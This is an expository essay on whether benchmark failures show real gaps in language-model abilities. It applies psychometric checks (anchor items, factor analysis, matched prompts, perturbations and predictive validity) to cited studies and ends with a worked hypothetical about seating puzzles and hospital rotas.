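Questions that are hard for people may not be hard for models. On the GRE, an American admissions test for graduate school, people do significantly worse on questions its publisher labels as harder. *From Test-taking to Cognitive Scaffolding* (2025) found no clear drop for language models.

Psychologists say a test has measurement invariance when its items measure the same thing in different groups. *Position* (2025), which argues for designing tests specifically for AI, treats this property as necessary for any valid comparison between people and models. Personality tests can lack it. According to *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), Dorner and colleagues gave a standard questionnaire to three language models, which tended to agree both with statements and with their opposites. The models' scores therefore could not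 mean what the same scores would for a person.

### The need for anchor items

To find a biased item, researchers need to compare people and models of equal ability, but ability is what the test was supposed to measure. The formula depends only on the difference between θ and b. Making every item three units harder for models therefore has exactly the same effect as making the models three units less able:

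| Item difficulty for people | People's success rate | Models' rate if equally able, with every item 3 units harder for them | Models' rate if 3 units less able, with fair items |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 88% | 27% | 27% |
| −1 | 73% | 12% | 12% |
| 0 | 50% | 5% | 5% |

Collecting more answers to the same items would not help, because both explanations predict the same answers.

The usual remedy is to include anchor items, which researchers have independent reason to consider fair to both groups. Suppose people get the anchors right 73% of the time and models 50% of the time. With a equal to 1, that is a difference of one unit in ability. If people get another item right 73% of the time and models 12%, the difference on that item is three units, one from ability and two from bias.

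In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) used anchors to study translated benchmarks. They tested about a hundred small language models on school mathematics problems in 11 languages and general-knowledge questions in seven. A model may be generally weaker in Swahili than in English, so they needed to separate that weakness from the effects of translation on particular questions. As anchors, they used the quarter of the questions whose difficulty ranking changed least across languages.

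Even after this adjustment, 48.3% of the other mathematics items and 31.8% of the other general-knowledge items were significantly harder or easier than in English. On the items with a significant shift, the chance of a correct answer changed by about 38 percentage points on average. Item bias can therefore be common even when the same models take both versions of a test.

A stable ranking does not prove that an item is fair. If translation made every Swahili question equally hard to read, the ranking would stay the same, and with this method the whole effect would look like a general weakness in Swahili.

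A comparison between people and models has the same problem when a side demand affects the whole test. If every item is a coloured grid that models misread, all the items may be harder for them by a similar amount, and a statistical search for biased items would then find nothing unusual.

Selecting items to separate people from models makes this problem worse. Items on which both groups do about equally well are natural candidates for anchors, but a designer who keeps only items that people pass and models fail discards them. Researchers then can't tell from the test scores whether the models are weaker or the items are unfair. They need anchors from outside the test, such as problems that require the same reasoning in a format that both groups can demonstrably read.

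### Whether other tests agree

A model that lacks an ability should do badly on different tests of that ability, and not equally badly on everything else. Factor analysis, a statistical technique for finding a few underlying abilities that could explain many scores, helps researchers look for this pattern. Its basic equation is:

x = Lf + e

Here x is a list of one model's scores and f is a shorter list of its abilities. L gives how strongly each test depends on each ability, and e contains the effects specific to each test, such as that of a confusing answer format.

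Larger language models do better on almost every test, which makes it hard to identify separate abilities. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) analysed the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 sets of tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection that includes logic puzzles, sarcasm detection and object counting. In an ordinary factor analysis, a single factor explained 72% of the variation that the tests shared. Larger models scored higher on this factor, so Kearns suspected that it mostly reflected size. If so, a model may fail the logic puzzles because it is small, without having a particular weakness in logic.

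Kearns therefore combined factor analysis with scaling laws, equations that predict a model's performance from its size. In the combined model, size influences each ability, and scores rise with ability along an S-shaped curve instead of a straight line. Three main factors then explained 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. The first mattered most for simple tasks such as counting objects, the second for tasks such as recognising sarcasm, and the third for tasks that require tracking changes over several steps.

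One way to check a claimed gap is to compare the model's results across different tasks. If a model can't keep track of changes, it should do badly at following objects that swap places and at working out the order of events, but it could still do well at counting.

The S-shaped curve seems to have done most to show that the single large factor was an illusion, though Kearns credits the inclusion of size. A version with the curve but no information about size gave almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%). Including size did give a better fit for the model's complexity, but the three factors still rose with size.

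Kearns also tested whether the estimated abilities could predict scores on a set of tasks left out of the analysis. The average squared error was 1.156, compared with 1.473 for an earlier method that has no term for the peculiarities of each test. The new method did better on 12 of the 19 sets, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.637), and about 70% of the average advantage came from one set. All the tasks were multiple choice, so a shared difficulty with that format could look like a shared ability.

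Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, found that two ways of checking validity can give conflicting results for leading models. Zhu tested whether four "economic" benchmarks, which imitate paid professional work or tasks that use tools, measure anything that other benchmarks don't. The data came from the Artificial Analysis leaderboard on 6 July 2026, which had enough scores on 12 benchmarks for 421 model configurations (each a model at one reasoning setting). Of these, 96 had scores on every benchmark.

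In one test, Zhu removed the part of each score that a model's release date predicted, then checked whether the economic benchmarks formed a separate factor. They did not, according to the rule Zhu had set in advance.

In the other test, Zhu predicted each economic score from the remaining 11 benchmarks, using either their average or three factors extracted from them. The three factors worked better, reducing the typical error from 0.474 to 0.433 standard deviations. The mean squared error fell by 0.037, with a 95% interval from 0.019 to 0.055. With tree-based prediction methods, the average did better, although those methods fitted the data less well.

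Zhu explains that a new factor has to account for more variation than chance would produce, which is difficult to show with 96 configurations, whereas even a slight improvement in prediction can be detectable. But the predictive result does not show that the economic benchmarks are special, because the three factors also improved predictions for the other eight benchmarks, and Zhu's method could use three economic benchmarks to predict the fourth.

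Zhu suggests that makers of a new benchmark run both tests. If the benchmark passes both, it measures a construct that the others don't. If it passes only the predictive test, it shares some structure with other benchmarks that a single average doesn't capture. If it passes neither, it mostly measures general progress again.

These results also suggest a stricter test for a specific gap, which is whether a model scores well below what its other results predict. The average of the other benchmarks explained 77% of the variation in economic scores, so a low economic score is mostly what one would expect from a generally weak model.

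Neither study can show that all models lack an ability people have. Factor analysis finds abilities through differences between test takers, and an ability that every model lacks creates no differences between models. Researchers could add people to the data, but they would then need to show that the items measure the same thing in both groups.

### Changing only the required ability

Researchers can remove a side demand while keeping the required ability the same. They can also keep the side demands and change the required ability. For example, two versions of a grid puzzle could have the same grids, the same correct answer and prompts of equal length, but one would require the solver to infer the rule while the other states it in the prompt.

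If a model scores 20% when it has to infer the rule and 90% when the prompt states it, the model can read the grids, apply a rule and write out an answer. Its failures on the first version are good evidence that it is weak at inferring rules. If stating the rule only raises the score to 25%, something else probably causes most of the failures. People should also take both versions, because stating the rule may help them just as much.

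Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, used closely matched prompts to test the claim that language models only reuse surface patterns, such as which words or letters tend to appear together, and cannot act on the meaning of an unfamiliar instruction. The researchers invented languages with features that are rare or unknown in real languages, described them without giving sample answers, and ran five older models 50 times on each task.

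In one set of tasks, some prompts contained a list of letter pairs that are rare in English. One prompt included the list but asked for an ordinary English story. Another described the pairs as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in that language. If models merely echoed the letters in the prompt, both prompts should have produced similar numbers of rare pairs. The table shows the median share of rare pairs, after the researchers had removed extra text from the answers:

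| Model | No list, English story | List, English story | List, story in the new language |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0.2% | 56.6% |
| OLMo | 0% | 0.6% | 70.7% |
| Qwen, with extended reasoning | 0% | 2.1% | 62.9% |

The list alone had a small effect, but the instruction about how to use it had a very large effect. The prompts also varied in other ways, so the comparison is imperfect, but the difference is far too large to attribute to echoing. This is strong evidence against the claimed gap in at least three models. Llama, which had no training in following instructions, barely used the letter pairs in either case.

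The models did much worse on a translation task in which the correct answer shared no characters with the prompt. Qwen's typical answer had a similarity of 0.65 to the correct one, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. GPT-4o scored 0.06, and OLMo and Llama scored 0. Zimmerman and colleagues note that such models score highly on established tests of reasoning and language. They think at least some of those benchmarks probably lack construct validity, because a model can pass them without the ability they are supposed to measure.

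That inference is weaker than their main result. The translation task also requires models to use digits and punctuation in unfamiliar ways, and its answers break into many more tokens than English text of the same length. The researchers acknowledge that their tests can't distinguish a model that didn't understand the rules from one that understood them but couldn't produce the right symbols. Anyone who uses these failures to discredit older benchmarks assumes that the new task is the valid one.

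### Small changes that cause large drops

*Line Goes Up?* (Fodor, 2025) argues that a model's failures after small changes to test questions reveal more about it than its total benchmark score. A model may have got its correct answers by memorising them or using a shortcut. If it understands an arithmetic problem, it should still solve it when the name changes from Anna to Omar and the number of apples changes from 12 to 15.

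The evidence comes from models that are now old. In one study, GPT-4 scored nearly 100% on some versions of a task about false beliefs and 0% on two slightly different ones. In another, scores fell by 1 to 9 points when researchers changed the names and numbers in school mathematics problems. Adding an irrelevant statement that seemed relevant lowered scores by up to 65 points, though only by 17 for o1-preview, an early reasoning model. Fodor doubted that reasoning models would overcome these weaknesses in general.

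These changes are useful because most of the test stays the same. If a model solves a problem and then fails when the names change, it clearly could read the question, write the answer in the right format and do the arithmetic. A total score alone can't rule out problems with these skills as the cause of a failure.

The main objection is that researchers often choose the changes because models fail on them. Fodor describes such tasks as "deliberately designed to be challenging" for models, which is again selection on failure. Suppose a model gets 90% of questions right, whatever the wording, and a researcher tries 40 harmless rewordings of a 50-question test. If the model's errors vary independently from one version to the next, its lowest score will typically be about 80%. If the researcher reports only that version, a harmless rewording will look damaging.

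Chance can't explain a drop of 65 points, so some of the changes caused failures. But the changes were found by searching for damaging ones, which limits how far the result generalises. A trick question that a model gets wrong shows a real weakness, but not how often that weakness matters. People also fall for trick questions. Many who know the story of Noah still answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, and psychologists don't treat this mistake as evidence that people can't read.

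Changes to names and numbers are less open to this objection, because researchers can generate them automatically without checking which ones cause failures. In the mathematics study, these changes also caused much smaller drops than the misleading statements did. For a fair estimate, researchers should define the set of allowed changes in advance, draw from it at random, report all the results, and test people on the same versions.

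### Whether the failure predicts other failures

When ARC Prize wrote in March that models could not adapt to unfamiliar situations, it implied that they would also fail outside its games. Psychologists call a test predictively valid if its scores predict another outcome, such as success in a job. To check whether failing a test predicts failing at a real task, researchers need to compare how models that failed the test and models that passed it do at that task.

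To tell whether a benchmark predicts failure at office work, we have to compare the models that fail it with the models that pass. Suppose 16 of the 20 models that fail the benchmark also fail at office work, and so do eight of the ten that pass. The failure rate at office work is 80% in both groups, so the benchmark result doesn't help predict which models will fail there.

Even a real difference between the two groups may have little to do with the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. Models that fail are often older and weaker at everything, so almost any hard test will predict their other failures. In Zhu's data, a model's release date and basic facts about its scale explained 46% of the variation in economic scores without any benchmark results. A claim that models lack adaptability, for example, needs a test of adaptability that predicts failures better than release date and the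 average of other scores do.

This check is impossible when every model fails, so the most severe failures are the hardest to validate when they occur. The models that ARC Prize tested in March all scored close to zero, so their scores varied too little to compare with how well the models did elsewhere.

Studies of this kind have produced mixed results. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models tests of sexism, racism and morality developed by psychologists for people. The scores did not match the models' behavior in practical tasks, and some correlations were negative, meaning that better scores went with worse behavior. But these tests measure attitudes, and a model can easily express an attitude in its answers that its behavior doesn't reflect. A hard mathematics test requires correct answers, so the result may not carry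 over to tests of ability.

Another study, by Wan and colleagues, addresses the question about ability more directly. Zhu reports that they built benchmarks for particular occupations. In most comparisons, these predicted scores on GDPval, a set of realistic professional tasks, at least as well as general benchmarks did. However, they tested only ten models, and GDPval is itself a benchmark.

None of these studies shows that a model's failure on a test of ability predicts failure at work outside benchmarks, beyond what its general weakness would predict. Zhu accepts that even a benchmark that passes both the structural and the predictive test may not predict performance on real professional tasks. Fodor describes interviews with 19 policy analysts, researchers and industry professionals who had used benchmarks to make decisions. Most doubted that the scores were very informative about real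 tasks.

Training for a test can also make its scores less predictive. Fodor notes that when people practise for an IQ test, their scores rise but predict their performance on other tasks less well. If developers train models on puzzles like those in a benchmark, researchers will need to recheck whether its scores predict performance on other tasks.

### One failure through all four checks

Suppose a new benchmark has 60 puzzles about seating guests at a dinner. Each has several rules, such as "Ben must sit beside Chen but not opposite Dora". People solve 80% of the puzzles, while a leading model solves 42% (25 of 60). The benchmark's makers announce that the model can't reason about rules that affect one another.

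Researchers first look for biased items. They use problems from an older test as anchors, because both people and the model can correctly restate the rules of those problems. People solve 88% of the anchors and the model solves 73%, a difference of one unit on the item response theory scale. The difference is about the same on the 40 seating puzzles that describe the table in words, where people solve 80% and the model solves 60%. On the other 20 puzzles, which show the table in a drawing, people still solve 80% but the model solves only 5%, a difference of more than four units. The drawings are therefore probably unfair to the model. When the puzzles with drawings are removed, the gap between people and the model shrinks from 38 percentage points to 20.

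The researchers next compare the model's scores on other tests with what its general results predict. It scores 58% on exam-timetabling problems and 61% on programming tasks with conflicting requirements, although the predicted score for each is about 75%. Its vocabulary and arithmetic scores are as high as predicted. The weakness therefore appears in several formats but does not extend to every skill.

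A follow-up test uses 200 pairs of seating puzzles, all generated before the model was run on any of them. Both puzzles in a pair have the same guests and equally long descriptions, but the rules interact in only one of them. The model solves 91% of the puzzles with independent rules and 57% of those with interacting rules, while people solve 93% and 82%. This is the best evidence so far that interacting rules cause the difficulty, because reading the puzzle and writing the answer are equally demanding in both versions.

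Finally, the researchers collect 50 real requests for hospital staff rotas, where each nurse's shifts limit everyone else's. They predict from the seating results that the model will break a rule in 20 or more of the rotas. It breaks a rule in only four, because it writes a short program to check each rota. When they take away its ability to run programs, it breaks a rule in 23.

The benchmark correctly identified a weakness with interacting rules, but its scores made the weakness look about twice as large as it is. The model can still draw up a hospital rota if the hospital lets it run a program.
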